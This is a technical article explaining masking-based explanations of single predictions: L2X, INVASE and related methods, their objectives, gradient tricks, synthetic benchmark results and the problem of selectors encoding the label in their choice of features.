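# Masking-based explanations of single predictions and how they compare in fidelity, cost and size

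## What it means to explain one prediction by hiding inputs

Masking-based explanation methods are used in machine learning to find which parts of an input a prediction depends on. They keep a few parts of the input, hide the others, and measure how much of the original prediction remains. For example, if a model reads a patient's whole record and predicts a 90 percent risk of death, nearly all of that figure may come from four or five entries. A good explanation keeps those entries and hides the rest.

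*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 explanation methods that work by removing inputs. Some are global and rate each input's importance across a whole dataset. Local methods explain one prediction at a time, which is useful because the inputs that matter can change from case to case. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients with chest pain. If the blood level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, cardiac imaging is more useful for predicting the risk of death. If the troponin level is normal, the heart is probably not the cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. Troponin is called a switch feature because its value determines which other features the label depends on.

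An instance is the input being explained, such as a patient record, a review or an image. Its features are its individual values (lab results, words, pixels), written x = (x_1, ..., x_d), and its label is y. A mask is a list of d ones and zeros that marks each feature as shown (1) or hidden (0). S is the set of shown positions, x_S denotes their values, and the explanation size is the number of features in S, or their share of all d. Usually, one neural network, the selector, reads the full instance and outputs the mask, and a second, the predictor, predicts the label from the masked instance alone.

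The masked instance keeps every visible value in its original place and fills the gaps with a value such as zero. The choice of filler matters a good deal. Position also matters, because the same number can mean different things for different features. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) point out in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* that a heart rate above 110 can occur in healthy people, while a body temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal.

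### The smallest subset that is enough

The formal aim, which Jethani and colleagues share with most of this literature, is to find for each instance the smallest subset S such that

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x).

The right side is the probability of the label given the whole instance, and the left side is the probability given only the values shown. Showing every feature always satisfies the equation, so the result is an explanation only because S must be as small as possible. The left side doesn't account for how the features were chosen, by a selector that had seen the whole instance. That choice can itself reveal the label, a problem known as encoding.

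Puli and colleagues illustrate the aim with three fair, independent bits a, b and c, and a label y. The bit c is a switch feature: if c = 1, y equals a with probability 0.9, and if c = 0, y equals b with probability 0.9.

Suppose a = 1 and c = 1. Then y = 1 has probability 0.9 whatever b is, so {a, c} is enough. Similarly, {b, c} is enough when c = 0. No single bit is enough. If we know only that a = 1, then y = 1 has probability 0.9 when c = 1 and 0.5 when c = 0. The two values of c are equally likely, so the average is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7. Knowing only c leaves the probability at 0.5. The right explanation therefore contains two bits, and which two depends on the instance.

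The smallest sufficient subset is not always unique. When a and b are equal, {a, b} is also enough, because the label matches their common value with probability 0.9 whatever the switch is set to.

### Measuring how far a subset falls short

On real data, the equation seldom holds exactly for a small subset of features, because many features carry a little information. Methods therefore need to measure how far a subset is from satisfying the equation, and four standard quantities do this.

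The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the label that actually occurred. With natural logarithms, which apply throughout, a perfect forecast scores 0 and worse ones score below that. Averaged over instances and labels, it becomes the expected log-likelihood. In the three-bit example a predictor that sees everything gets 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or about −0.325. A predictor that sees nothing can only say 50–50 and gets ln 0.5, about −0.693. Other choices fall in between:

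| Features shown | Expected log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| none | −0.693 |
| c, always | −0.693 |
| a, always | −0.611 |
| any one pair, always the same | −0.509 |
| a and c if c = 1; b and c if c = 0 | −0.325 |
| all three | −0.325 |

Each score assumes the best possible forecast from the visible values. The table also shows the advantage of a local explanation over a global one, since a pair chosen for each instance loses nothing, while every fixed pair loses about 0.18.

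The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty in the label before any bits are seen. It equals the negative expected log-likelihood of the best forecast, which here is 0.693. The conditional entropy H(y | x), the uncertainty left after seeing all three bits, is 0.325.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two forecasts. KL(p ‖ q) is the sum over labels of p(y) log[p(y) / q(y)], which equals the average log-likelihood lost by forecasting with q when p is the truth. For example, forecasting 50–50 when the truth is 90–10 lowers the average log-likelihood from −0.325 to −0.693, a loss of 0.368. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, an explanation's expected log-likelihood is lower than the full instance's by the average KL divergence between p(y | x) and p(y | x_S). This gap is zero only when the formal aim holds for practically every instance.

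Because p(y | x) does not depend on the mask, choosing masks to minimize the KL divergence is the same as choosing them to maximize the log-likelihood of the labels (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026, *Hide&Seek*). This means masks can be chosen using labels, without knowing the true p(y | x).

Mutual information measures how much a set of features reduces uncertainty about y: I(x_S ; y) = H(y) − H(y | x_S) for a fixed S. It is 0.082 for a alone and 0.368 for all three bits. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, built the method L2X around maximizing it, while the later methods INVASE and REAL-X start from the KL divergence. But Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, show that, apart from how they carry out the optimization, all three methods maximize the likelihood of the labels under one general probabilistic model.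 They differ in how they draw masks, limit explanation size and fill in the hidden features.

### Subsets and rankings

Many popular tools return a list of importance scores instead of a subset. Users can turn these scores into a subset by keeping either the k highest or all those above a threshold. Selectors often score features first too. The network in L2X outputs one weight per feature, and Chen and colleagues keep the k largest. Ellinson and colleagues count a feature as selected when its mask value, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.5. In *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking*, Peng, Fang and Li (2023) distinguish top-k ranking, where the user fixes the number of features in advance, from binary selection, where the number varies from instance to instance. In *INVASE*, Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019) let the number vary and describe the fixed number as a key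 limitation of earlier methods.

Scores and subsets give different information, though, as the three bits show. A Shapley value, the kind of score that the widely used method SHAP estimates, is the average change in a prediction when a feature is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. When a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the probability of y = 1 rises from 0.5 with nothing shown to 0.9 with everything shown. The Shapley values split this gain of 0.4 into 0.3 for a, −0.1 for b and 0.2 for c, so a and c rank highest, as they should. If b is 1 instead, the prediction is still 0.9, but the split becomes 0.3 for a, 0.1 for b and 0 for c.

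The switch, c, gets a score of zero because with a = b its setting makes no difference to this prediction. Cutting the list after two features gives {a, b}, which happens to be enough. But the scores don't show that two is the right place to cut, and a reader could easily take c's zero to mean that the rule ignores c.

### Explaining the data or explaining a model

The equation p(y | x_S) = p(y | x) does not specify where y comes from. If y is the recorded label, the explanation concerns the process that produced the data, such as which measurements bear on whether this patient dies. It concerns the model if y is the output of a trained model, in which case it shows which measurements the risk score depends on. Puli and colleagues criticize the literature for often blending the two. They separate them by holding the distribution of the inputs fixed and taking y either from the data or from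 the model's predicted probabilities. Every formula above then applies to both cases.

The explanation of a model can still differ from the explanation of its training data. Suppose a model trained on the three-bit data has learned to use only a, and predicts y = a with probability 0.7. Then {a} is the correct explanation of this mediocre model, because the model's output depends on nothing else, but it is a poor explanation of the data, which requires two bits.

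Senetaire and colleagues call training on recorded labels In-Situ and training on a given model's outputs Post-Hoc. Post-Hoc training can involve three networks: the model being explained, the selector, and a predictor trained to reproduce the model's outputs on masked instances. The original model can also serve as the predictor, but if it was trained only on complete inputs, masked inputs will differ from its training data.

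When features are correlated, a valid explanation can consist of features that the model doesn't use. If b were an exact copy of a, then {b} would be a valid explanation for the model that reads only a, because seeing b reveals a and hence the model's output. Even with y taken from the model, the formal aim only requires the features to be informative about the output.

Researchers have argued over the same point for Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such scores, separates an interventional version, which measures how the prediction would change after forcing a feature to a baseline value, from a conditional version, which measures how the expected prediction changes after observing the feature. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum object that the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland reply, in effect, that the interventional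 version tests the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) says the choice depends on the explanation's purpose. In its experiments with linear models, interventional values were the better guide to changing a model's prediction. On biological data, conditional values recovered more of the truly relevant features from a sparse model, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group.

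It seems right to choose between the two versions according to what the reader wants to know. Someone contesting a credit decision wants to know what the model uses, while a biologist looking for genes wants to know what carries information. The formal aim for masks is conditional, since p(y | x_S) averages over the hidden features as they occur alongside the visible ones. The two versions are the same in the three-bit example because the bits are independent.

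### Searching afresh or training a selector

An exact search for the smallest sufficient subset of d inputs would have to consider up to 2^d masks. That is 8 masks for three bits, 2,048 for eleven features and around 10^236 for a 28-by-28 pixel image, so every practical method avoids checking them all.

Per-instance methods repeat the whole procedure for each new input. Occlusion hides one feature or image patch at a time and records how much the prediction changes. LIME generates many altered copies of the instance, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the outputs. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model on many subsets of the features.

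Occlusion takes the least computation of these methods, but it tests one feature at a time and so misses features that can substitute for each other. In the three-bit example, let a = b = c = 1 and hide a bit by setting it to zero. Zeroing c doesn't change the prediction, because the label then follows b, which is also 1. Zeroing b doesn't change it either, because the label follows a when c is 1. Only zeroing a changes the prediction, so occlusion reports a alone, which gives a probability of 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the full instance.

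LIME and Kernel SHAP evaluate features in combination, which takes thousands of runs of the original model per instance, according to Chen and colleagues. Amortized methods spread the computation across instances by training one selector on the whole dataset. Each new instance then needs only a single pass through the selector. The extra network has to be trained first, as Senetaire and colleagues note, so the approach is worthwhile when there are many instances to explain or when the answer has to come quickly. For a handful of predictions from an existing model, a per-instance search may well take less computation overall.

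A selector also learns from all instances at once, so it can pick up regularities that a search around one instance would not find. But a fault in its training objective can affect every explanation it produces, whereas a search that goes wrong for one patient need not go wrong for the next.

### Test data with known answers

For most real instances nobody knows the right subset. Researchers therefore test selectors on synthetic data, where the formula for the label settles which features matter. The standard collection has six sets, Syn1 to Syn6. Each instance has eleven independent features X1 to X11, all from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e^U). The sets differ only in U, given here as Ellinson and colleagues define it, with abs for the absolute value:

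| Set | U | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | X1 · X2 | X1, X2 |
| Syn2 | X3² + X4² + X5² + X6² − 4 | X3 to X6 |
| Syn3 | −10 sin(0.2 · X7) + abs(X8) + X9 + exp(−X10) − 2.4 | X7 to X10 |
| Syn4 | Syn1 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn2 | X11 with X1, X2 or with X3 to X6 |
| Syn5 | Syn1 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn3 | X11 with X1, X2 or with X7 to X10 |
| Syn6 | Syn2 if X11 < 0, otherwise Syn3 | X11 with X3 to X6 or with X7 to X10 |

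Syn1 is harder than it looks because X1 and X2 carry information about the label only when taken together. In Syn1 to Syn3, the relevant features are the same for every instance, so a global method could find them. Syn4 to Syn6 add a switch feature, X11, which is negative half the time. Syn4 and Syn5 have three relevant features when X11 is negative and five otherwise, while Syn6 always has five. Jethani and colleagues use Syn4 to Syn6 under the names S1 to S3.

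Comparing results from different papers needs some care because their data sets differ. The sets here are based on similar ones in the L2X paper, but Chen and colleagues used ten features, a switch feature with values clustered around −3 and +3, and −100 sin(2 · X1) + 2 · abs(X2) in place of the gentler terms of Syn3.

Two rates measure how accurately a method selects features. The true positive rate is the share of relevant features that the method selects, and the false discovery rate is the share of selected features that are irrelevant. A perfect method has a true positive rate of 100 percent and a false discovery rate of 0.

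Both rates measure a selection against the formula that generates the label, which is slightly different from measuring it against the formal aim. In the three-bit example with a = b = c = 1, the formula makes a and c relevant. The subset {a, b} is enough to predict the label as well as possible, but its true positive rate and false discovery rate are both 50 percent. Such coincidences have probability zero when the features are normally distributed, as in Syn1 to Syn6, so the two standards agree there.

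A fixed explanation size also distorts the rates. On Syn4, a method that ranks features perfectly but must always show five finds every relevant feature, but two of its five choices are irrelevant whenever X11 is negative, so its false discovery rate averages 20 percent. A method that shows every relevant feature except X11 and no irrelevant ones has a false discovery rate of 0. Its true positive rate on Syn4 is two thirds when X11 is negative and four fifths otherwise, or about 73 percent on average.

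## L2X and INVASE: learning a selector with fixed or varying size

L2X and INVASE both train the selector and the predictor together, so each adapts to the other. In L2X, the user sets a number k before training, and every explanation has k features. INVASE adds a penalty for each feature shown, so the number can differ between instances. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in a weight changes the loss. But mask entries are either 0 or 1, so a small change in the selector usually leaves the mask unchanged and provides no gradient to learn from. The two methods get around this problem in different ways.

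### The aim of L2X

L2X explains a trained model, so y is the model's output and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to each label for a complete instance. Training requires a collection of inputs and the model's probabilities for them, but no recorded labels. Chen and colleagues look for the selector that solves

maximize I(x_S ; y), where S has k features and may depend on x.

Mutual information is an average over all instances, but Theorem 1 of the L2X paper shows that the problem splits into a separate one for each instance. The best selector picks

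S*(x) = the subset S of size k that minimizes E[−log p(y | x_S) | x],

where the expectation is over labels drawn from the model's full forecast, p(y | x). The quantity −log p(y | x_S) is also the length of the message needed to transmit the label y in a code designed for the forecast p(y | x_S). The best k features are therefore those that let a receiver who sees nothing else learn the model's output from the shortest message on average.

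In the three-bit example, take k = 2 and the instance a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, for which y = 1 has probability 0.9. Showing a and c gives a forecast of 0.9 and an expected message length of 0.325. Showing a and b, or b and c, leaves the forecast at 0.5 and the length at 0.693, so {a, c} is the optimal selection under the theorem.

The proof starts with a single instance, where a selector that chooses at random among subsets can't do better on average than one that always takes the best subset. Averaging over instances preserves this inequality. Conversely, if a selector sometimes picks a worse subset on a group of instances with positive probability, its mutual information is strictly lower. The result supports training one selector for all instances, since a flexible enough network could match the best choice for each. But the theorem, like the formal aim, doesn't account for how the selector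 chose S, so encoding is still possible.

### Where the predictor comes in

Writing out the mutual information gives

I(x_S ; y) = E[log p(y | x_S)] + H(y).

The entropy H(y) doesn't depend on the selector, so only the first term matters. But most models give probabilities only for complete inputs, and p(y | x_S) is unknown. Each subset also has its own conditional distribution, and there are about 2.6 × 10^19 ways to choose 10 words from a 400-word review.

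L2X replaces the unknown probability with a learned forecast, q(y | x_S). For any q,

E[log p(y | x_S)] ≥ E[log q(y | x_S)],

and the gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence between p and q. The right side is called a variational lower bound: it never exceeds the target, and it reaches the target when q is correct. L2X maximizes it over the selector and q at the same time. A better q brings the bound closer to the true value, while a better selector raises the true value itself.

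But a poor q can mislead the selector. Suppose the mask shows only a in the three-bit example. The correct forecast assigns probability 0.7 to y = a and has an expected log-likelihood of −0.611. An overconfident predictor that assigns 0.9 would score 0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1, or about −0.765. That is worse than the −0.693 for showing nothing, so an informative feature would look harmful until the predictor improved.

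One neural network, the predictor, supplies q for all the subsets. It receives zeros in place of the hidden features. For text, each word is represented by a vector of numbers, and L2X sets a hidden word's whole vector to zero. After training, the selector alone serves as the explainer.

### Drawing k features with a usable gradient

The selector in L2X gives each feature a weight. Chen and colleagues use the two-step Gumbel-softmax trick to turn these weights into a random choice of features that still has a gradient.

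The first step draws one feature at random, with probability p_i for feature i, in a way that keeps the noise separate from the weights. For each feature, it draws a number u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes the Gumbel noise G_i = −log(−log u_i). It then picks the feature with the largest log p_i + G_i, which is feature i with probability exactly p_i.

The second step replaces "take the largest" with a smooth approximation:

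C_i = exp((log p_i + G_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j) / τ).

The values C_1, ..., C_d lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how close they come to selecting a single feature. For example, suppose three features have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise is 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives about −0.49, −0.20 and −1.91, so feature 2 has the largest value. With τ = 1, the three values of C are 0.39, 0.52 and 0.09. With τ = 0.1, the setting in the L2X paper, they are 0.05, 0.95 and almost 0. A low temperature gives a nearly discrete mask, and the formula still has a gradient with respect to every p_i.

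This draws one feature. For k features, L2X repeats the draw k times with fresh noise and takes the largest value that each feature received in any draw:

V_i = max(C_i^1, ..., C_i^k).

The predictor receives the instance multiplied by V, feature by feature. The final objective is

maximize E[Σ_y p(y | x) log q(y | V ⊙ x)],

where ⊙ stands for that multiplication. Everything in it is differentiable except at ties, so each training step can update the selector and the predictor together.

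The k draws are independent, so the same feature can come up more than once. If a selector spreads its weight evenly over ten words and gives none to the rest, ten draws will cover only about 6.5 of them on average. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) corrected this by adding the noise once to every feature and taking a smooth version of the k largest sums, which can't repeat a feature. In one example, L2X could have kept all six words of the review "read the book forget the movie" but dropped some, and the sentiment model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. Across the whole test, the new sampler raised agreement with the model modestly, from 90.7 to 91.7 percent for word explanations and from 82.9 to 83.2 percent for sentence explanations.

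After training, L2X drops the noise and selects the k features with the largest weights from a single pass through the selector. Chen and colleagues timed how long each method took to explain 10,000 synthetic instances on one graphics processor. L2X was the fastest excluding training time, and it was faster than LIME and Kernel SHAP even with training included.

### Ten words, one sentence or four patches

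The main score in the L2X paper is post-hoc accuracy. It is the share of test instances for which the original model predicts the same label from the masked instance as from the full one:

post-hoc accuracy = share of instances where the top label of p(y | masked x) equals the top label of p(y | x).

The model being explained makes both predictions, so the trained predictor is not used to compute the score. The score measures agreement with the model, so a mask that preserves one of the model's mistakes counts as a success. The score also ignores confidence. The six-word review would pass as long as the label stayed the same, even though the model's confidence had fallen close to chance. Zero-filled inputs raise further problems, which are better discussed with the other scores based on deleting and keeping features.

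Chen and colleagues ran the main test on IMDB movie reviews, using 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The reviews averaged 231 words. The model to be explained was a convolutional network that classified reviews as positive or negative with 90 percent accuracy. With k = 10, the network's prediction from the ten selected words matched its original prediction for 90.8 percent of the reviews.

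Chen and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 500 of the reviews from the ten words alone. The workers agreed with the model 84.4 percent of the time, compared with the 83.3 percent that Chen and colleagues cite for people who read the original reviews. This difference doesn't show that ten words are clearer than the whole text, because the sampling error on 500 reviews is about three points either way. The workers also found some selections neutral, and these counted as neither positive nor negative. Still, the result suggests that the selected words carry sentiment that people recognize.

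In a second IMDB test, L2X explained a different network, a hierarchical LSTM, by selecting one sentence from each review. Post-hoc accuracy was about 84 or 85 percent (the paper's text and results table differ slightly), and human agreement was 77.4 percent.

The image test used handwritten 3s and 8s from the MNIST collection. The model was 99.7 percent accurate on 1,984 test images. L2X divided each 28-by-28 image into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels and showed the model only four, hiding 92 percent of the image. The model's prediction stayed the same for 95.8 percent of the images.

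These figures are high, but Chen and colleagues give no scores for other methods on the reviews or the digits, nor for features chosen at random. With only two possible labels, even a bad explanation can often leave the prediction unchanged. They compared L2X with other methods on synthetic data, ranking features by importance and checking how high the truly relevant ones came. L2X did best on the additive set and the set with a switch feature. It tied with DeepLIFT and SHAP on a set like Syn1, and nearly every method did well on a set like Syn2. In these tests k equaled the true number of relevant features, which users of real data don't know.

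### What a fixed size costs

On Syn4, three features matter if X11 is negative and five matter otherwise, so no single k is right for every instance. Yoon's (2020) dissertation, *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, which describes INVASE in full, reports L2X's results separately for the two groups. The table below compares these results with the best rates any method could reach with the same k. Each cell gives the true positive rate and then the false discovery rate, in percent.

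| k | Best possible, X11 < 0 | L2X, X11 < 0 | Best possible, X11 ≥ 0 | L2X, X11 ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 / 0 | 71.1 / 28.9 | 60 / 0 | 57.2 / 4.6 |
| 4 | 100 / 25 | 81.0 / 39.2 | 80 / 0 | 74.9 / 6.3 |
| 5 | 100 / 40 | 89.9 / 46.0 | 100 / 0 | 84.6 / 15.4 |

Much of L2X's error comes from fixing k. At k = 5, its false discovery rate is 46 percent when X11 is negative, but even a perfect method would have a rate of 40 percent, because only three features are relevant. At k = 3, it finds 57 percent of the relevant features when X11 is positive, close to the maximum possible of 60 percent. But L2X still misses 29 percent of the relevant features at k = 3 when X11 is negative, even though k is then exactly the right size. Letting the size vary would remove the error caused by a wrong k, but not these misses.

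### INVASE puts a price on each feature

INVASE has no k. It minimizes

E[KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x_S)) + λ |S|],

where |S| is the number of features shown and λ is the sparsity penalty, the price of one feature. Here y can be either the recorded label or the output of a trained model.

The selector outputs a separate probability p_i for each feature, and INVASE decides whether to show each one with an independent random draw that gives 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise (a Bernoulli draw). The probability of a whole mask s = (s_1, ..., s_d) is the product

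π(s | x) = Π_i p_i^(s_i) (1 − p_i)^(1 − s_i).

In L2X the weights are shares of a fixed total, so one feature's weight can rise only if another's falls. INVASE's probabilities have no fixed total, so all of them can be high for one patient and low for the next. The expected number of features drawn is the sum of these probabilities. *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) therefore describes the penalty as one on the selector's output, while Yoon defines it on the number of features drawn. The two penalties are equal on average.

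INVASE trains three networks:

- The selector reads the full instance and outputs the probabilities p_1, ..., p_d.
- The predictor forecasts the label from the masked instance. It also receives the mask, so that it can tell a hidden feature from one whose value happens to be zero.
- The baseline network forecasts the label from the full instance.

INVASE trains the predictor and the baseline to minimize the negative log-likelihood of the labels. The difference between their losses estimates the KL divergence, because it measures how much worse the prediction becomes when the predictor sees only part of the instance. Since the predictor learns from true labels and not from the baseline's predictions, Covert and colleagues regard the predictor as the model that INVASE explains. If so, INVASE as usually trained explains a different kind of model than L2X does, one that has adapted to masked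 inputs.

### Learning from random draws

The masks that INVASE draws are strictly ones and zeros, so there is no smooth path from the predictor's loss back to the selector. INVASE uses the score-function gradient instead, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. Let R(s) be the cost of mask s, that is, the loss difference plus λ times the number of features shown. The selector should minimize the expected cost, Σ_s π(s | x) R(s). While the selector is being updated, R(s) is just a number attached to each mask, so only π has a gradient:

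∇ Σ_s π(s | x) R(s) = Σ_s R(s) ∇π(s | x).

Because ∇π = π ∇log π, the right side equals

E[R(s) ∇log π(s | x)],

with the expectation over masks drawn from π. INVASE can estimate this by drawing a mask, computing its cost and multiplying by ∇log π. It never has to differentiate the cost, which is why the penalty can be the plain count of features.

For one feature the formula is easy to follow. If its probability is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), then the derivative of log π with respect to h is s − p. Let R1 be the cost when the feature is shown and R0 the cost when it is hidden. The average gradient is

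p(1 − p)(R1 − R0).

If showing the feature is cheaper, this is negative, and gradient descent raises h and with it the probability of showing the feature.

The estimate is right on average but noisy, because a single draw mixes the effect of the mask with the difficulty of the instance. Suppose p = 0.5 and an instance is hard to predict, so that R1 = 2.1 and R0 = 2.5. A draw that shows the feature gives a gradient of 2.1 × 0.5 = 1.05, and one that hides it gives 2.5 × (−0.5) = −1.25. The mean is −0.1, which has the right sign, but the standard deviation is 1.15.

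The baseline network removes most of this noise. If its loss on the same instance is 2.0, subtracting it leaves differences of 0.1 and 0.5. The two possible gradients become 0.05 and −0.25. Their mean is still −0.1, but their standard deviation falls to 0.15. The baseline's loss never changes the mean, because it doesn't depend on the mask and ∇log π averages to zero. This is an actor–critic method, with the selector as the actor that chooses a mask and the predictor as the critic that scores it.

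Some noise remains even with the baseline. Ellinson and colleagues say that the actor–critic method gives good results but makes INVASE slow to train. Chen and colleagues had considered score-function gradients for L2X but preferred the Gumbel-softmax trick, partly because its gradients vary less in practice. The trick's drawback is that the predictor is trained on features multiplied by fractions, whereas the final explanation either includes a feature or leaves it out.

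Users can turn the probabilities into a definite explanation by keeping every feature with p_i above 0.5. Because the draws are independent, this gives the most probable mask. It can be misleading when the selector splits probability between interchangeable features. If two such features each have a probability of 0.4, at least one of them appears in 64 percent of random draws, but the 0.5 cutoff removes both.

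### How lambda sets the size

Lambda has the same units as the log-likelihood. Showing another feature is worthwhile if it reduces the KL divergence by more than λ. A small change to the three-bit example shows how one value of λ leads to explanations of different sizes. Let y equal a with probability 0.9 when c = 1, as before, but let y be a fair coin flip when c = 0.

When c = 0, showing nothing gives the correct forecast of 0.5, so the best explanation is empty. When c = 1, the best explanation depends on λ. The table gives the total loss for each option, assuming correct forecasts from the visible values.

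| Shown when c = 1 | KL divergence | Cost at λ = 0.05 | Cost at λ = 0.15 | Cost at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| a | 0.116 | 0.166 | 0.266 | 0.416 |
| a and c | 0 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |

At λ = 0.05, it is best to show two features when c = 1 and none when c = 0, an average of one. At λ = 0.15, it is best to show only a, and the average falls to half a feature. At λ = 0.3, every explanation is empty. The switch, c, is the first feature dropped as λ rises, although the label depends on it.

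Experiments show the same trade-off. Sun (2022), in *Toward Causal-Aware RL*, adapted INVASE to find which of a robot's or game character's possible actions matter for a task, and first tested the adaptation on synthetic data. Sun notes that a large λ tends to produce a selector that shows no features, because hiding them all easily avoids the penalty before the predictor has learned how to use them. Sun therefore increased λ gradually from zero, and at first also discouraged the selector from showing fewer than half the features. On Syn5, a final λ of 0.2 gave a true positive rate of 99.3 percent and a false discovery rate of 1.6 percent. With a final λ of 0.3, these fell to 96.8 and 1.0 percent, so the selector made fewer false discoveries but missed more relevant features.

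The size of INVASE's explanations varies on real data. Yoon applied it to MAGGIC, which holds records of 40,409 heart failure patients with 31 features each, to predict death from any cause. The average selection probability was 42.5 percent, equivalent to about 13 features. It was 53.2 percent, or about 16 features, among patients with diabetes and 39.3 percent, or about 12, among those without it. Nobody knows the correct number of features for these patients, so these results can't establish whether INVASE adapts the size correctly.

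A fixed k is easier to understand and to control. A doctor who has time to read five items can ask for five, and two methods that both show five features are easy to compare. Chen and colleagues think the user should choose k, although they allow that it can also be tuned. With INVASE, the user sets λ, trains the system and only then learns how long the explanations are. Changing the average length requires retraining, and a λ that works for one dataset may not work for another. Papers also define λ differently. Ellinson and colleagues divide the penalty by the number of features d, so the same λ penalizes each selected feature much less in their formula.

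Fixing k is probably better when the explanation has to fit a fixed amount of space on a screen. A penalty is more suitable for finding out how much evidence a prediction depends on, because fixing k sets that amount in advance.

### INVASE's original results

Yoon tested INVASE on Syn1 to Syn6 with 10,000 instances for training and 10,000 for testing, then added 89 irrelevant features for a total of 100. Each cell below gives the true positive rate and the false discovery rate in percent.

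| Set | INVASE, 11 features | L2X, 11 features | INVASE, 100 features | L2X, 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 6.1 / 93.9 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 81.4 / 18.6 |
| Syn3 | 92.0 / 0 | 69.4 / 30.6 | 100 / 0 | 57.7 / 42.3 |
| Syn4 | 99.8 / 10.3 | 79.5 / 21.8 | 66.3 / 40.5 | 48.5 / 46.4 |
| Syn5 | 84.8 / 1.1 | 74.8 / 26.3 | 73.2 / 23.7 | 35.4 / 60.8 |
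| Syn6 | 90.1 / 7.4 | 83.3 / 16.7 | 90.5 / 15.4 | 66.3 / 33.7 |

The dissertation gives L2X's k as 4 for Syn1 to Syn5 and 5 for Syn6. That can't be right for Syn1, where only two features matter and a false discovery rate of 0 requires k = 2. The dissertation's formula for Syn3, which includes the terms −10 sin(2 · X7) and 2 · abs(X8), also differs from the one Ellinson and colleagues use. This difference affects Syn5 and Syn6 as well, so later results on these three sets are not directly comparable.

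INVASE does at least as well as L2X on every dataset, but it isn't the best method on all of them. With 11 features on Syn3, LIME found 98.1 percent of the relevant features, and an ensemble of decision trees, a global method, found all of them.

L2X's collapse on Syn1 with 100 features probably happens because it rarely selects X1 and X2 together, and they are useful only as a pair. If L2X starts with equal weights and draws two features out of 100, it gets that pair about once in 5,000 tries, compared with once in 60 when there are 11 features. INVASE can start with every selection probability near one half, so about a quarter of its masks show both. It can then learn which of the other features to remove, which is much easier than finding a rare pair.

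Sun reproduced INVASE's published results on Syn4 to Syn6 more closely with 11 features than with 100. With 11 features, the true positive rates were within three percentage points of the published ones. With 100 features, the true positive rate was 27.0 percent on Syn4, compared with the published 66.3 percent, and 56.4 percent on Syn5, compared with 73.2 percent.

Yoon also tested whether hiding features helps prediction, by training a new network on only the selected features. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On Syn4 with 100 features, a network trained on all features scored 0.558, one trained on every feature relevant to at least one instance scored 0.774, and one trained on INVASE's selections scored 0.787. The gains on medical records were small. For predicting death within three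 years in MAGGIC, the score was 0.722 with INVASE and 0.720 without it. For predicting death from prostate cancer within ten years, in a set of 38,001 people with 106 features, it was 0.673 with INVASE and 0.657 without it. These gains may partly reflect something other than better selection, because the new network could also learn from which features were hidden.

The separate results for the two groups in Syn4 show that INVASE can select too many features even though its explanation size is flexible. When X11 is positive, it selects all five relevant features and almost no others. When X11 is negative, it selects 99.5 percent of the three relevant features but has a false discovery rate of 24.6 percent, or roughly one unnecessary feature per explanation.

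On Syn5, INVASE instead misses relevant features. When X11 is negative, it finds only 69.2 percent of them, about two out of three, and Yoon reports that the missing one is X11, which the selector almost never showed. Yoon's explanation is that samples with negative X11 and the remaining samples have no other relevant features in common, so the predictor can in effect learn a separate network for each group without seeing X11. The selector still uses X11 to decide which features to show, but the explanation doesn't reveal this.

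## How jointly trained selectors hide the answer in the choice of features

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on images of handwritten digits and let it select only one pixel from each image. Its predictor still classified 96.0 percent of the test images correctly, close to the 97.8 percent for a network that received every pixel. But a separate predictor, which had not been trained with the selector, was right only 11.4 percent of the time when given the same pixels. Always predicting 1 would be about as accurate, since 1s make up 11.35 percent of the test images.

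One pixel doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit. Most pixels in these images are close to black or white, so a predictor that sees only a given pixel's value can make roughly two different guesses, which cover only about two of the ten digits. The rest of the 96 percent accuracy must come from the choice of pixel. The separate predictor had trained on random masks that showed about half of each image, so a single pixel was unfamiliar to it and its 11.4 percent accuracy may be too low, but that can't explain a gap of 85 points.

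Jethani and colleagues arrived at a size of one pixel by trying six sizes between 1 and 200 pixels and keeping the smallest one whose accuracy was within 5 percent of the full network's. This seemingly reasonable rule favors encoding, because a selector that hides the answer in its choice of features needs fewer of them.

### The mask as a code

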